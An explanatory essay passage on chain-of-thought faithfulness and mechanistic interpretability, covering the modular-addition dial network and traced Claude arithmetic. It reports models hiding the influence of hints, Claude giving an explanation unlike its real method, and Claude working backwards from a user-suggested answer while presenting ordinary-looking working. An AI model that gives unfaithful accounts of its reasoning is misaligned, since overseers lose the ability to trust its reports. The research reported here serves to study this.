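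The networks often wrote an invalid search and then a correct path, especially on mazes unlike those they had trained on. The researchers then trained other networks on data that paired each maze with the search record from a different maze. These networks found correct paths about as often as before, and sometimes more often. Accuracy fell only when the training data mixed correct and swapped records. Kambhampati and colleagues suggest that the networks benefit from a consistent pattern in the training data, regardless of what the pattern means.

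They found something similar in larger models. They trained Llama and Qwen models, which had already learned from ordinary text, to write intermediate steps before answering questions. Models trained on incorrect steps followed by correct answers did even better than models trained on correct steps.

A network trained on swapped records can't be finding its path by following the search it writes down, because that search is for a different maze. Intermediate text can therefore help without being meaningful, but this result doesn't show that the text is meaningless in a model trained on sensible working.

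Producing extra tokens before answering can help a model even when those tokens are only dots. In 2024 Jacob Pfau, William Merrill and Samuel Bowman trained small networks to detect whether any three items in a list add up to zero. On the longer lists, networks that had to answer immediately were right about two-thirds of the time, while those that first produced a row of dots were nearly always right. A network does a fixed amount of calculation for each token, so extra tokens let it do more before answering. But the networks learned to use the dots only when trained on specially designed examples, so models don't automatically benefit from them.

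Some of the text that large reasoning models generate seems to have little effect on their answers. Quanta Magazine describes a 2025 study of openly available models by researchers at Northeastern University and the University of California, Berkeley. The study found that between 30% and 60% of the steps had minimal effect on the answers to mathematics questions, and that removing half of them barely reduced accuracy. Young cites a 2026 study by Boppana and colleagues, who examined the internal activity of models and found that the models often reach an answer early and then continue generating text.

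A reasoning step can be faithful even if removing it wouldn't change the answer. A student who solves the pipe problem and then checks it by a second method has done both honestly, but would give the same answer with either one alone. Settling on an answer early is a more serious problem if the later text reads as though the question were still open.

### When the written steps do the work

Suppose a ball is under one of five cups, and a text describes a thousand swaps between them. A language model has a fixed number of layers, so it can carry out only a limited number of steps in a row before it produces the next token. If it writes down where the ball is after each swap, it can read its last note and do one more small step. Writing dots instead doesn't help in the same way, because dots don't record where the ball is. Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal have proved that, under common assumptions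 about which problems are hard to compute, networks of this kind can solve some problems with intermediate text that they can't solve by answering directly.

In such cases the text is likely to be faithful because the model depends on it to reach the answer. If someone changes "the ball is under cup 3" to "cup 4", the rest of the answer should change too. In 2023, Tamera Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic tested this on Claude models by cutting chains of thought short or inserting mistakes. These edits often changed the answers on some tasks but rarely did on others.

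The hints in Chen and colleagues' test were so simple that a model could pick the professor's answer without any working, so it had no need to write about the professor. In 2025 the research organisation METR used hints that a model had to work out before it could use them, and the chains of thought almost always showed the model doing so. As with the people who listed what they cared about in a home, a model's report is better evidence about steps it had to work through explicitly than about a slight influence on its answer.

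This partly supports the mathematicians who read a model's working on a hard problem. Sébastien Bubeck told Quanta Magazine that anyone could look at the chain of thought behind the unit-distance proof, but OpenAI had published a summary, which two people had rewritten with the help of another model. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic don't publish the raw text that their reasoning models produce, so outsiders can't run these tests on the strongest systems. Every researcher Quanta Magazine interviewed accepted that failures in smaller models may not carry over to these systems. Successes in smaller models may not carry over either.

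Developers also partly choose how readable a model's intermediate text is. DeepSeek first trained R1-Zero only on whether its answers were right, and the model's intermediate text mixed English with Chinese. According to Kambhampati and colleagues, the company then trained it on tidier text, which made its answers slightly worse. In another of the group's studies, people who saw a model's intermediate text trusted its answer more, whether or not the answer was correct. A chain of thought can therefore look convincing because developers wanted it to be readable, and readers who can't check the answer can't tell when this has happened.

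### A network that learned to add on a dial

Block argued that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing behind it. Researchers can now examine some of that processing directly in trained networks. In a field called mechanistic interpretability, they study the numbers inside a network to try to work out what procedure it has learned.

The best-understood example is a very small network that Neel Nanda and colleagues studied in 2023. It learned a form of modular addition that uses only the 113 numbers from 0 to 112. Counting past 112 returns to 0, as a clock returns to 1 after 12, so 100 + 50 gives 150 − 113 = 37. The network trained on 30% of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible questions.

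It soon got all the training questions right and nearly all the others wrong. It had memorised the answers. The researchers kept training it on the same questions, and much later it became almost perfect on the ones it had never seen. They then worked out how it was adding two numbers *a* and *b*:

1. It turns each number into an angle on a dial and stores the sine and cosine of that angle. The angle for *a* is *wa*, where *w* = 2π*k*/113 and *k* is a whole number.
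2. It combines these by a formula from school trigonometry, cos(*wa* + *wb*) = cos *wa* cos *wb* − sin *wa* sin *wb*, and a similar one for the sine. This adds the two angles.
3. It gives every possible answer *c* a score of cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when *c* is the right answer.
4. It does this for five values of *k*, adds up the scores and chooses the answer with the highest total.

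In practice, the network needs more than one value of *k*, because each value rules out mistakes that another would allow. With *k* = 1, the number next to the right answer scores cos(2π/113) ≈ 0.998, so the network could easily confuse the two. With *k* = 52, that neighbour scores about −0.97, but the number two places away scores 0.88.

The explanation based on sines and cosines might have fit the network by accident, so the researchers tested it by removing parts of the network's calculation. The network failed when they removed the parts that used the five values of *k*, but it did as well as before or slightly better when they kept only those parts.

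They could also follow the procedure as it developed. The network became able to answer new questions rather suddenly, but the dial method had been developing inside it for a long time while its answers to those questions were still poor. The network later lost the memorised answers. A test of only the training questions would have shown a perfect score throughout this period, first from memory and then from a general method.

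A tester could have learned that much by asking new questions. Looking inside also shows why the network succeeds, which scores alone don't, and so gives a reason to expect it to succeed on every other pair of numbers on the dial. It can also show which general method the network uses. Ziqian Zhong and colleagues found in 2023 that small changes to such a network can lead it to learn a different procedure for the same sums and score equally well.

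### How Claude added 36 and 59

Large language models are much harder to analyse. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku answers short questions. They built a simpler stand-in for the model, with parts that respond to recognisable things such as "a number ending in 6", and tracked which parts influenced which others. They then changed the activity of some parts in the real model to see whether its output changed as expected.

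When Claude added 36 and 59, it used two routes in parallel. One estimated the rough size of the total. The other computed the last digit, since a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Claude needed both to get the exact answer. If the rough estimate puts the total between 88 and 97, for instance, only 95 ends in 5.

When asked how it got 95, Claude described the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. This is a correct way to add, but the researchers saw the model use two parallel routes instead. Claude was trained on many explanations of addition written by people, and they don't describe two parallel routes. Like Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers, it gave the usual explanation for such an answer.

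Claude wrote this explanation after the answer, so it is little evidence about a chain of thought, which comes before the answer. Researchers on the same project also examined chains of thought. When Claude had to calculate with the square root of 0.64, its internal steps matched the ones it wrote. In another problem, it had to find the cosine of a large number, which it couldn't do, and the user suggested a final answer. Claude worked backwards from that suggestion to a value for the cosine that would lead to it. Both written solutions looked like ordinary working, and only the evidence from inside the model showed that Claude had produced them differently.

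This method has serious limits. The researchers said it gave them a satisfying account for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples come from that quarter. The stand-in doesn't behave exactly like the model. The researchers studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model from 2024, using questions far shorter than a mathematical proof.

Researchers can also disagree about how a model does arithmetic. Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues (2024) concluded that several openly available models use a "bag of heuristics", many small rules that each recognise a pattern, such as a result within a certain range. Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark (2025) studied some of the same models and concluded that they add by combining angles, rather like the small network on its dial. Both could be partly right, since a large model might use many small rules to carry out something close to the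 dial method. But only the description in terms of angles makes a model sound as if it understands addition.

### Which procedures count as understanding?

The philosophers Pierre Beckmann and Matthieu Queloz propose an answer in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025). They take understanding to consist in seeing connections, and distinguish three levels at which a model might have an internal structure that does something similar:

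- Conceptual understanding: the model has one internal representation that responds to the many forms in which a thing appears, such as a city's name in different languages and descriptions of its landmarks.
- Understanding of the state of the world: the model connects such representations to record facts, and updates them when things change.
- Principled understanding: the model stops relying on separate facts and has a compact procedure that produces them all. Their example is the network that replaced its memorised sums with the dial method.

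This gives researchers something definite to look for, and it fits the view that understanding means grasping how things depend on one another. In the pipe problem, the multiply-and-divide recipe does not distinguish filling from draining. A model that represented each pipe's rate, with a minus sign for a drain, would have the relevant connection. A researcher could test for this by reversing the sign inside the model and seeing whether the answer changed from 2 hours to 6.

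A pocket calculator is a problem for the third level because it also produces countless sums from one compact procedure, yet few people would say that it understands addition. One reply is that neither the calculator nor the small network reaches the first two levels. The network's 37 isn't connected to thirty-seven apples or to the number after 36, so the network has at most a very narrow kind of understanding. Beckmann and Queloz could also reply that engineers put the procedure into the calculator, while the network found its own, but this reply is weaker. Where a procedure came from doesn't change what it does, and someone could copy the network's numbers into a new machine that had never learned anything.

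Someone who agrees with Searle will object that a compact procedure is still only symbol manipulation. Evidence about mechanisms can't settle that dispute, because it just shows in more detail which symbols the system manipulates and how. Beckmann and Queloz can leave Searle's question open, because they claim only that the structures serve a function similar to the one understanding serves in people. But a reader who wanted to know whether models *really* understand may feel that they have changed the subject.

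Beckmann and Queloz themselves discuss the main difficulty, which comes from cases like Claude's addition. A large model can have several mechanisms for the same task that run in parallel, some general and some closer to a shortcut. Finding a general procedure somewhere in the model therefore doesn't show that the procedure produced a particular answer, or that it will produce the next one. Beckmann and Queloz conclude that models' understanding, where they have it, is very different from ours, and that asking for a simple yes or no is a mistake.

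Claude may not be so different from us. Someone who is quick at mental arithmetic might work out 36 + 59 by subtracting 1 from 36 + 60, then explain the sum to a child by carrying the 1. Her explanation describes another method, but we wouldn't conclude from this that she doesn't understand addition. She could also say why both methods give the same answer, and she would notice if they didn't. Of the abilities Hills lists, Claude can find the sum and explain a way of finding it, and it could get full marks for both on a test. Whether it understands addition in Hills's sense depends on whether the two abilities are connected, so that a mistake in one would lead it to question the other. An examiner could start by giving it a column addition with the carried 1 left out and asking whether the total is right.
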